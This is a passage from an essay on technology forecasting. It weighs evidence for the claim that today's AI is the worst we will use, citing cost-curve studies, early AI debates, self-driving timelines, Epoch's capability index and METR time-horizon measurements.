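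It is uncertain whether production causes the savings. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so falling costs may partly cause the rise in production. Lafond and colleagues mention research on technologies whose costs kept falling steadily even when experience did not grow exponentially. Their forecasts also used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

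In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used a method tested on more than 50 technologies to put probabilities on future energy costs. They argue that most energy models had overestimated the cost of moving to clean energy because the models underestimated how fast renewables would spread and get cheaper. In *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, Baumgärtner (2025) forecast the components of solar and wind costs separately and found that solar power will probably keep getting cheaper. Wind may soon reach its lowest cost, in which case its past trend is already a poor guide to its future costs.

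No forecasting method is generally accepted. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extended past trends and noted that the best method depends on the data, the field and the forecast's purpose. Farmer and Lafond present their own model as a simple benchmark that better methods should be able to beat.

### Choosing what to compare it with

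People who argue about the slogan usually rely on examples, such as Concorde for sceptics and computer chips for enthusiasts, and both sides have many to choose from. One technology that got worse is enough to refute the claim that technologies *always* keep their gains, but it gives little evidence of how likely the next one is to get worse.

Astral Codex Ten criticizes the argument that today's worries about AI must be unfounded because an old panic over coffee was. A single case can refute only someone who was completely certain, and few people are. Beyond that, its value as evidence depends on how the speaker found it. If someone went looking for a case on their side, finding one is almost no evidence, because cases exist on both sides.

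A critic who searches a list of 66 technologies for one that stalled will almost certainly find one, whether 5% or 50% of technologies stall. The chance is about 97% in the first case and practically 100% in the second, so the example should hardly change anyone's mind about how common stalling is. If the critic had instead picked one technology at random and it turned out to have stalled, that result would be ten times as likely under the 50% figure as under the 5% one.

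An enthusiast's list of successes has the same weakness, and making the list longer doesn't fix it. It is easy to find twenty technologies that improved for decades, whether most technologies improve for that long or only a third of them do.

Selection has also misled sceptics. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) identify selection as one reason energy forecasts have been unreliable, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*. Baumgärtner's thesis describes several researchers who concluded from how fast earlier technologies had spread that solar and wind power could not grow faster. One group, relying on the history of fossil fuels, thought growth above 7% a year was unlikely. Another looked at about 40 technologies and set the limit at 15%. Only four of those it analysed had grown faster, but the group had left out mobile phones and internet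 use, which had grown by up to 30% a year.

Researchers set limits on the growth of wind and solar by comparing them with products such as washing detergent and black-and-white televisions. Most of the limits turned out to be reasonable for wind, which suggests that the researchers were not simply careless. But the comparisons did not suit solar, whose generation has grown by an average of 32% a year over 45 years. The researchers had no way to tell from the products' growth rates which technology the comparisons would suit.

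Sceptics who fit S-curves can also misjudge a trend, predicting that a technology is about to stall when it is not. In 2017, one group predicted that the world's total solar and wind capacity would level off at around 1.8 terawatts in 2030, but it had already reached 2.4 terawatts by 2023. Wagenvoort (2026) found that the standard ways of fitting these curves tend to put the ceiling too low.

Solar modules could reasonably be compared with several kinds of technology. They generate electricity, like nuclear plants, whose costs rose. They contain silicon, like computer chips, whose costs fell by about 40% a year. They are mass-produced, like television sets, whose prices fell by about 7% a year. Farmer and Lafond largely avoid having to choose among these comparisons by estimating the drift and noise from solar's own history. They use other technologies to estimate how far off such forecasts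 tend to be.

Estimating the chance of getting worse from a technology's own past prices works only if it has a long history. If Farmer and Lafond had had the same estimates of d and K for solar modules but only six years of prices, their formula would have put the chance of no improvement by 2030 at about 16% instead of 5%. Even 16% is too low, because six years are also too few to measure the noise reliably. A forecaster with so little data has to use data from other technologies to judge whether the early trend will last, and should choose those technologies before checking how they turned out.

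## Whether steady improvement reaches the level a use needs

A long record of falling prices can make further improvement likely, but most buyers want to know whether a technology will be good enough for a particular job by a particular date. AI researchers were already arguing in the 1960s about how well anyone could predict this from early progress.

### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. His work on the problem convinced him that computers could translate well only when the material was simple or someone had simplified it. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes a more general mistake he later warned about, "the fallacy of the first step". When someone gets a computer to do something new, even badly, people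 assume that more technical work will make it flawless. Bar-Hillel thought the step from nothing to a bad performance was usually much shorter than the step from a bad performance to a good one.

Bar-Hillel gave the example of a chess program. If it plays the first six or seven moves well, he said, nobody can conclude that it will play the rest of the game well. He was due to say this at a conference in October 1967. The day before his talk, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert told the same audience about a program by Richard Greenblatt that played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted in his talk that he seemed to have been wrong, and later went to MIT to play the program. It made standard opening moves, each within a second or so. On the tenth move, Bar-Hillel played something that experts would not recommend. The program took about a minute and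 a half to reply, then made such a bad mistake that he was clearly going to win. Its good opening had shown only that it could follow known openings.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel had been too generous. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people who claim to have taken a first step toward a goal need some reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach it. Without one, they may be moving away from it. In 2012 he compared this to climbing a hill, which gives nobody any assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. More time and money might overcome the distance Bar-Hillel warned about, but they would not help if, as Dreyfus warned, the steps led in the wrong direction.

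The reasoning they both attacked goes like this:

1. A system now does a task that no system could do before, but does it badly.
2. More work of the same kind will turn a system that does a task badly into one that does it well.
3. So more work will make this system do the task well.

The first premise is usually true, but the second is sometimes false. The imaginary claims-checking system, for example, improved every year but could never pass 94%. So an early success does not show that the goal can be reached.

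An early success is still some evidence that a project will reach its goal. Suppose that every project that reaches its goal has an early success, and so do 60% of the projects that don't. Someone who gave a project a 20% chance beforehand should give it about 29% after an early success.

The fallacy also does not show that a goal is out of reach. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds. Anyone who saw it as a first step towards flying across the Atlantic was right, because two British pilots made that flight nonstop in 1919.

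### Papert's reply, and the opposite mistake

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is a scathing reply to Dreyfus's early articles. Papert mainly objected that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work. For instance, Dreyfus doubted that computers could handle large amounts of information, because searching a long list takes too long. Papert compared this to assuming that you have to read the whole telephone directory to find one number. Dreyfus had also drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

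Some of the failures had ordinary causes. Dreyfus noted that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block, and thought this a bad sign for anyone hoping to build a robot that could play table tennis. According to Papert, the delay came from the robot's electronic eye, a slow device the researchers had chosen because it was easy to program. They cut the time by a factor of ten before Dreyfus's article was in print.

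Dreyfus had also written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program, and he lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. But he had also argued that AI was close to a boundary it could not cross, and Papert thought this left him with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus had relied on misleading evidence to locate the boundary. If it was not, the boundary lay beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers who hoped their programs would match ordinary people were not deluding themselves.

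Dreyfus's later record is mixed. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he wrote that recognising something as complex as a human face seemed to need abilities "beyond the reach of digital machines". Millions of people now unlock their phones by looking at them. But he was mainly criticising programs that check a list of traits chosen by a programmer, whereas today's face recognition uses neural networks, which learn from examples. He even mentioned that a computer could simulate a neural network, and that such a program would not be the kind he was attacking. He was largely right about the method but wrong to extend his claim to all digital machines.

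Dreyfus did better on dates. He was right to distrust the date in AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But someone who had concluded that computers would never play great chess would have been as wrong as Simon.

To conclude from a failure today that a technology will always fail, you need to know that the cause of the failure will last. Forbes retells two stories about lions that Papert and Bar-Hillel told at the 1967 conference when they disagreed about causes. In Papert's, a psychologist advised new teachers to spend three months in a circus, because a trainer whose lion does not learn a trick can blame only himself. In Bar-Hillel's, a student tried to teach the lions chess, then conversation, and finally asked to spend the night in their cage, after which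 nobody heard from him again. Bar-Hillel thought that, as far as anyone knew, only humans could converse intelligently, and that people would have to find out how they do it before they could build a machine that did. Chatbots now hold long conversations, although nobody has found out how humans do it.

Papert suggested sorting barriers by their cause. Some are absolute, because no finite machine can do the task. Others exist because nobody knows how to do it yet, it would cost too much, or too few talented people are working on it. Only an absolute barrier justifies saying "never". But a shortage of ideas, money or people can easily last ten years, which is too long for a company that needs the technology in five.

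### Why the last part can be the hardest

Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it completes n steps without a mistake is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
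| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Both sides can use this table. A sceptic can point out that a system with 99% accuracy per step looks almost perfect in a short demonstration but fails a 100-step job nearly two times in three. An enthusiast can reply that going from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a chart of accuracy, yet raises the success rate on that job from 37% to 90%. A system can therefore improve for years without being useful and then suddenly become useful, and someone who watches only whether it completes the whole job may see no progress until then.

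How long this takes depends on how fast the error rate falls. If a system halves its error rate every year, it needs about 3.3 years to go from 90% to 99% accuracy per step. To complete 99% of 100-step jobs, it has to reach about 99.99% per step, which takes another 6.6 years. That last gain of about one percentage point takes twice as long as the nine-point gain before it, even though the error rate keeps halving every year.

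The formula underestimates how often a system completes a job if the system can recover from mistakes. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten of them, 99% accuracy per step is as good as 99.9%. Mistakes may also cluster in a few hard jobs. A system that did 99% of jobs perfectly and got every step of the rest wrong would still average 99% per step, but it would complete 99% of its jobs instead of the 37% the formula predicts. A buyer should therefore measure how often the system completes the whole job rather than calculate it from its accuracy per step.

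The remaining errors often get harder to remove, because engineers fix the common ones first and the rare ones take longer to observe. If 100 test cars each drive 100 miles a day, a situation that comes up once in a million miles will occur only about once every 100 days, so engineers may wait most of a year to see it three times.

It also takes a long time to show that rare errors have become rare enough. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. A company testing self-driving cars would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars kill people less often than that. Two million miles without a death is very little evidence, because human drivers would most likely have the same record over that distance.

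### What happened to the self-driving forecasts

In October 2015, a Google test car drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in it. Over the next year or so, many people in the industry predicted when further advances would come. Quartz collected several of the forecasts in the table, and The Ringer (2019) reports the one by Chris Urmson, who led Google's project.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
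|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google | Driverless cars so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence | In 2020, the public could ride in them only in and around Phoenix, Arizona |
| Elon Musk, Tesla (2016) | A Tesla would drive itself from New York to Los Angeles by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan (2016) | Autonomous driving in cities by 2020, driverless cars probably by 2025 | Nissan sold neither by those dates, but other companies ran robotaxis in several cities by 2025 |
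| Ford (2016) | Fully self-driving vehicles by 2021 | Ford postponed the launch to 2022, then gave up |
| John Zimmer, Lyft (2016) | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | They provided almost none in 2021 |

Pushing Pixels' *Hindsight 2021* (2021) reprints a passage in which Zimmer said that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most Lyft rides "across the country". By 2019, when Lyft went public, it had moved the target to 2029. Ford blamed the coronavirus for its delay to 2022, GearBrain reported, but its chief executive had already said in April 2019 that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". In late 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving system.

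In 2016, Business Insider ran a headline predicting that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. *In the age of AI advances, self-driving cars turned out to be* (Rose Law Group Reporter, 2020) found that fully autonomous cars were still unavailable in 2020 outside special trials. That October, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, opened its driverless service around Phoenix to the public with a fleet of hundreds of cars. In December, Uber sold its self-driving unit.

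In 2019, The Ringer noted that self-driving cars and the technology behind them were still improving, even as executives admitted that their predicted dates had been wrong. Someone who said in 2016 that self-driving cars were the worst they would ever be was therefore right about the technology in general, but this would not have helped a Lyft investor who was counting on Zimmer's five-year timeline.

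Some sceptics then made the opposite mistake. In October 2023, California ordered Cruise, a General Motors company, to take its robotaxis off the streets after one hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics must have felt vindicated by the order, but it applied only to Cruise. The sceptics were right about Cruise, because General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis about a year later, but Waymo continued to operate.

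Waymo was carrying passengers in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the regulator's figures, which show that Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that month, 50% more than a year earlier. The figures also show uneven progress. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months until the end of July, and it gave 3% fewer rides from July to September than in the previous three months, despite the record September. Nearly half of its miles in that quarter had no passenger on board, up from 41%. Collisions, including any minor contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

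The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a long-standing critic of self-driving forecasts, thinks the key measure is how often a human has to step in. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) expects Waymo and Amazon's Zoox to determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about four times for every 100 rides in California, and the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Two quarters are too few to show that improvement has stalled, but if the rate stays the same, Waymo will need more remote staff as its cars drive more miles.

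Tesla started carrying passengers later than Waymo. In June 2026, it had about 50 robotaxis in Austin, while Waymo had more than 250, and Tesla's customers sometimes waited over half an hour, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). By mid-November, Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless use in Texas, 186 more than Waymo, although Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car may not be carrying anyone. Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without a supervisor by the end of September, while Waymo's had driven more than 200 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

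Whether self-driving cars have become "good enough" therefore depends on the use. They are good enough for a trip across a city where a company has chosen to offer the service. Companies are still extending their service areas piece by piece, and in October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five cities (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Nobody yet sells a car that will take its owner anywhere while the owner sleeps. Tesla says its customers' cars may drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only within its robotaxi zones (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, 2026).

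Even if the technology reaches the level Musk promised, some people who paid for self-driving will not get it in the car they bought unless Tesla replaces the car's computer. In 2019, Musk said it was "financially insane" to buy anything other than a Tesla that would be able to drive itself, according to Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* New Teslas that year came with a computer called HW3. Tesla has since told HW3 owners who paid for its self-driving software that their computers cannot run it without supervision, and UA.News reports that the company has announced no clear plan to upgrade them.

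### Betting on the next model

Suppose a company follows Kevin Weil's advice and builds a product that today's AI models can barely support. The product costs $1 million to build and brings in $3 million if the models become reliable enough in time, and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that they do, the expected profit in millions of dollars is:

3p − 1

The company makes money on average only if p is more than one in three. It can know that the models will never get worse and still not know whether p is 10% or 90%.

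The company could still lose money even if it were sure that the models would eventually be good enough. Suppose that staying in business costs it $1 million a year, and that each year there is a 25% chance that the models become good enough. They almost certainly will in the end, but the company will on average wait four years and spend $4 million to earn $3 million.

Weil's advice makes more sense if the possible return is larger. At $20 million, the company needs only a 5% chance of success. An investor who backs fifty such companies can afford for most of them to fail, but each company's founders usually have only that one bet. OpenAI, where Weil worked, also risks less than the developers he was advising, because it earns money when they use its models, whether or not their products succeed.

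A company can often do better by investing in stages. Suppose it spends $100,000 on a prototype and the other $900,000 only if a new model passes its tests. If p is 20%, building the whole product now loses $400,000 on average, while building it in two stages makes $320,000. A rival that builds early might take half the sales while the company waits, but even if that cuts the return to $1.5 million, the company still makes $20,000 on average.

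Splitting the bet works only if the company can tell when a model is good enough. It can find out with *evals*, tests of how well a model does a specific task, which Weil stressed in the same interview. The show notes of Lenny's Podcast give the example of a model that is 99.95% accurate at one task and 60% at another, which a company should know before it designs a product around either. Running the same evals on each new model would also show the company the trend for its own task, and so give it a better estimate of p than it could get from the slogan.

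### When to assume that this is the worst AI you will ever use

Ethan Mollick's rule is sound advice when being wrong does little harm. Suppose retrying a failed task takes ten minutes, and an AI that could do it would save you five hours a month. Over a year it would save 60 hours, so a retry is worth the time if it has even a 0.3% chance of working.

The rule is also sound when a plan depends only on the floor claim. A teacher whose students can already get a chatbot to write a passable essay should assume they will still be able to next year, and change how she sets and marks essays. Her plan works whether chatbots improve a lot or not at all. Similarly, a company that expects better tools should not sign a ten-year contract for today's.

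The argument is bad advice when people use it to justify giving up something they cannot easily get back. Zimmer also predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. A city that believed him in 2016 could sensibly have put off building a car park, since it could always build one later. But if it had closed a railway line and sold the land, expecting driverless cars to replace the trains, it would have had great trouble reopening the line.

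The same applies to people's skills. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. AI did get much better at reading scans, and many radiologists now use it. But training a radiologist takes about ten years, so hospitals that had followed his advice would have lacked radiologists they still needed.

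## What the record of AI capabilities adds to the claim

In April 2024, Sam Altman predicted that his listeners at Stanford would never again have to use a model dumber than GPT-4, and that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each be a big jump. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so his prediction can now be checked.

### Scoring Altman's prediction

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. The score rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so Altman was right about both jumps. GPT-5's release disappointed many people, partly because OpenAI had already delivered most of the improvement through earlier models. Its o1 model had reached 142.3 in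 December 2024, about two-thirds of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Those scores are for the most capable models. When Altman spoke, the free version of ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5, so most ChatGPT users went on using a weaker model than GPT-4. In May, OpenAI gave free users limited access to the better GPT-4o, but they fell back to GPT-3.5 whenever they reached the limit. His prediction was therefore wrong for free users for about three months, until OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 in July.

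The claim has held up well since then. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) counted 18 organisations with models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, and he could run some models of that standard on his laptop. He also noted that free access to the best models had lasted only a few months, ending when OpenAI reserved its strongest model for people who paid $200 a month.

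The gap in access between users has become very wide. The programmer Thorsten Ball, in *Joy & Curiosity #105*, describes people who run billions of words through the latest models in a week, and others whose employers allow them $50 a week for GLM 5.3, a cheaper Chinese model. But even GLM 5.3 is far better than GPT-4. Altman promised only that nobody would have to go back to GPT-4, and cheap models could satisfy that promise within a year.

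### How Epoch builds its index

A single test is a poor way to track AI progress over the long run. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models learn to ace a new test almost as soon as it appears, and that scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old scores.

Epoch gets around this by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test. The score it expects a model to get on a test is:

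1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability C equals a test's difficulty D should score 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results at once. Because many models have taken both older and newer tests, Epoch can put GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra on one scale, even though you would learn almost nothing about GPT-4 from a test hard enough for Astra. The scale's numbers are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

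| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

The apparent steady acceleration in the table depends on which four models it lists. Epoch's analysis found that the best score began rising about 90% faster around April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

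Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. Test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Lewis adds that any success at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and a higher success rate would be a bonus.

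This is a serious problem for claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, since both compare the sizes of different gains. It matters much less for Altman's prediction, which is about the order of GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6, because test scores can be used to rank them.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses a scale that is easier to understand, based on how long a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

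To measure how well AI models complete long tasks, METR combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a programmer between one and 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems that experts work on for eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, tested the models on the same ones, and fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the best models almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely at tasks that took more than four hours.

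METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, so it doubled about every five months between the two. It reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. METR also corrected its method that month, which cut its earlier estimates for recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to less than two months of progress at the recent pace.

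METR says "at least" because its tasks no longer measure the best models well. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The problem began before Mythos. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the true figure for Opus 4.6 could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress.

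In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

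A 50% success rate is a low standard. Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR has no figures for 95% or 99% success, the reliability many users need, but its curve can be used to estimate them roughly. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon of about 16 hours. If the curve keeps that slope, the model's odds of success are about 16 hours divided by the length of the task, so it would succeed 95% of the time at tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% of the time at tasks of about 10 minutes. Nobody has tested this, and the remaining failures may have causes unrelated to length.

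The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out, as METR's researchers acknowledge, that a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were too similar to its own staff. An error in the human times would shift every model's horizon, but it would create a trend only if the times were wrong by different amounts for short and long tasks.

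### Newport's question and what followed

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* whether the AI people were using was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He thought GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others.

Newport had a reason for his doubts beyond one disappointing release. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved through pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He reported that after GPT-4, AI companies gained less and less from expanding pretraining, so they turned to post-training, which refines a finished model for particular kinds of tasks. He compared this to souping up a car instead of building a better one. He expected gradual gains on specific tasks, without the large leaps some chief executives had promised.

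The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked at the same release that month in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* and saw no slowdown. METR's horizon had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But he had thought horizons might reach 8 hours by then, and they had not come close. He agreed with Newport that there had been no very large jump.

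Three months later, many programmers changed their minds about what AI could do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and OpenAI released several versions of GPT-5.1 the same month. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since" (reposted in Willison, 2026). In *November Inflection*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) describes November 2025 as an important point in AI-assisted programming.

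These models were only slightly better than the ones before them. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, says that a small improvement sometimes takes a model across "an invisible line where something that didn’t really work starts working". This can happen with long jobs because a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a job with a hundred steps.

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, written a year after Opus 4.5, Willison (2026) counts two more inflection points. In June and July 2026 he got access to Claude Fable 5, the first of a class of models that can usually solve a problem by brute force if given a goal and the right tools. Months later, he gave two such models five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

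The third moment came in September and October, when models got good at 3D modelling and making games. Willison was still telling audiences in September that designing a fun game seemed to need a human. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his dull strategy game "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. He is unsure whether Fable 5.2, his favourite model in November, is a fourth turning point or just a steady improvement.

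Willison is one expert user, and he builds software, where AI has improved most. But his timeline shows that the answer to Newport's question was no for programmers, and that this became clear after about three months. The ECI rose 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, faster than in the earlier period that had impressed people.

Newport was closer to the truth about where the gains would come from. Much of the progress since then has been in coding and mathematics, where companies can check a model's answers automatically and train it on the results. But he underestimated how much these narrower gains could add up to. Pretraining may also not have stalled. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 showing that its models had kept getting better at predicting text during pretraining.

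### If every exponential flattens

Sceptics often respond to charts like METR's by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered them in "The Sigmoids Won't Save You" in May 2026. He agrees that no process can grow for ever, but he objects when people use this fact to dismiss a forecast without saying when the growth will stop.

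Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling* lists some of Alexander's examples of forecasters who expected a trend to turn too soon. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to bottom out. A paper from Wharton fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons just before the next model came out. Alexander chose these cases to make his point, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. His example of the airspeed record is a trend that did stop.

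AI's time horizon almost certainly has a ceiling, if only because computers and money are finite. A ceiling of 20 hours would mean that progress is nearly over, while a ceiling of 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work, would leave room for ten more doublings. As with any logistic curve, the early data would look almost the same in both cases. Knowing only that a ceiling exists therefore doesn't help a company decide what to build next year.

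Someone who has no idea what causes a trend can fall back on its age. If today is equally likely to be any point in the trend's life, the chance that it lasts at least another y years is:

age / (age + y)

METR's data start in 2019, so the trend is about seven years old. Under the rule, a version of the Lindy effect, it has an 88% chance of lasting another year and a 50% chance of lasting another seven. The faster growth since 2024 is only about three years old, so it has a 75% chance of lasting another year. The estimate therefore depends on when someone says the trend began. In a discussion of the Astral Codex Ten post, one reader doubted that the rule works for trends at all, because they are not "static objects".

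A sceptic makes a much better case by naming a reason for progress to slow. Early in 2026, the forecast *METR Time Horizons* noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Companies at first used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount very quickly. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power, so the forecast expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027.

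METR's November update does not show a clear slowdown, but the forecast still has a year to run. Even if reinforcement learning stops producing gains, companies could find another method. By one reader's account, a later Astral Codex Ten post argues that companies are content to scale up their current methods and would all start looking for new ones if scaling stopped working. Another reader thought today's models face a deeper limit, because they stop learning once a company releases them. Nobody knows how long it would take to remove that limit.

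### Where progress has been slower

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do on their own staff's work, which is messier than a test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

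In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's first set of these figures as showing little progress. The longer series makes that reading hard to defend for success rates. His newer argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is about how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time. He puts this at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long.

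Part of the gap comes from how METR times the tasks. It uses skilled programmers who are new to a problem, and an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this, but a tenfold difference still leaves a factor of three or four to explain. The most likely explanation is that real work is less clearly specified than a test and harder to check.

A rough calculation shows how OpenAI and Naam can both be right about the pace. It fits one curve like METR's to OpenAI's two success rates for March and another to the two for October. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about two and a quarter hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range those points cover. OpenAI's staff may also have given the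 agents harder work as the models improved. But if the pattern is real, agents are getting much better at long tasks that someone will check and only slightly better at short tasks done without checking.

METR found a similar weakness in judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nobody can quickly and automatically tell a good answer from a bad one.

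Mathematicians and novelists who heard the slogan in 2024 have since seen very different results from AI. Zvi reported in his newsletter in late November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with a proof that a computer can check line by line. The same newsletter described AI as "remarkably bad" at writing, and Ethan Mollick also thinks it is still weak at long fiction.

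### What the trend depends on

AI models keep improving only if companies choose to keep building data centres, supplying them with electricity and paying researchers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and data centres, partly in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising.

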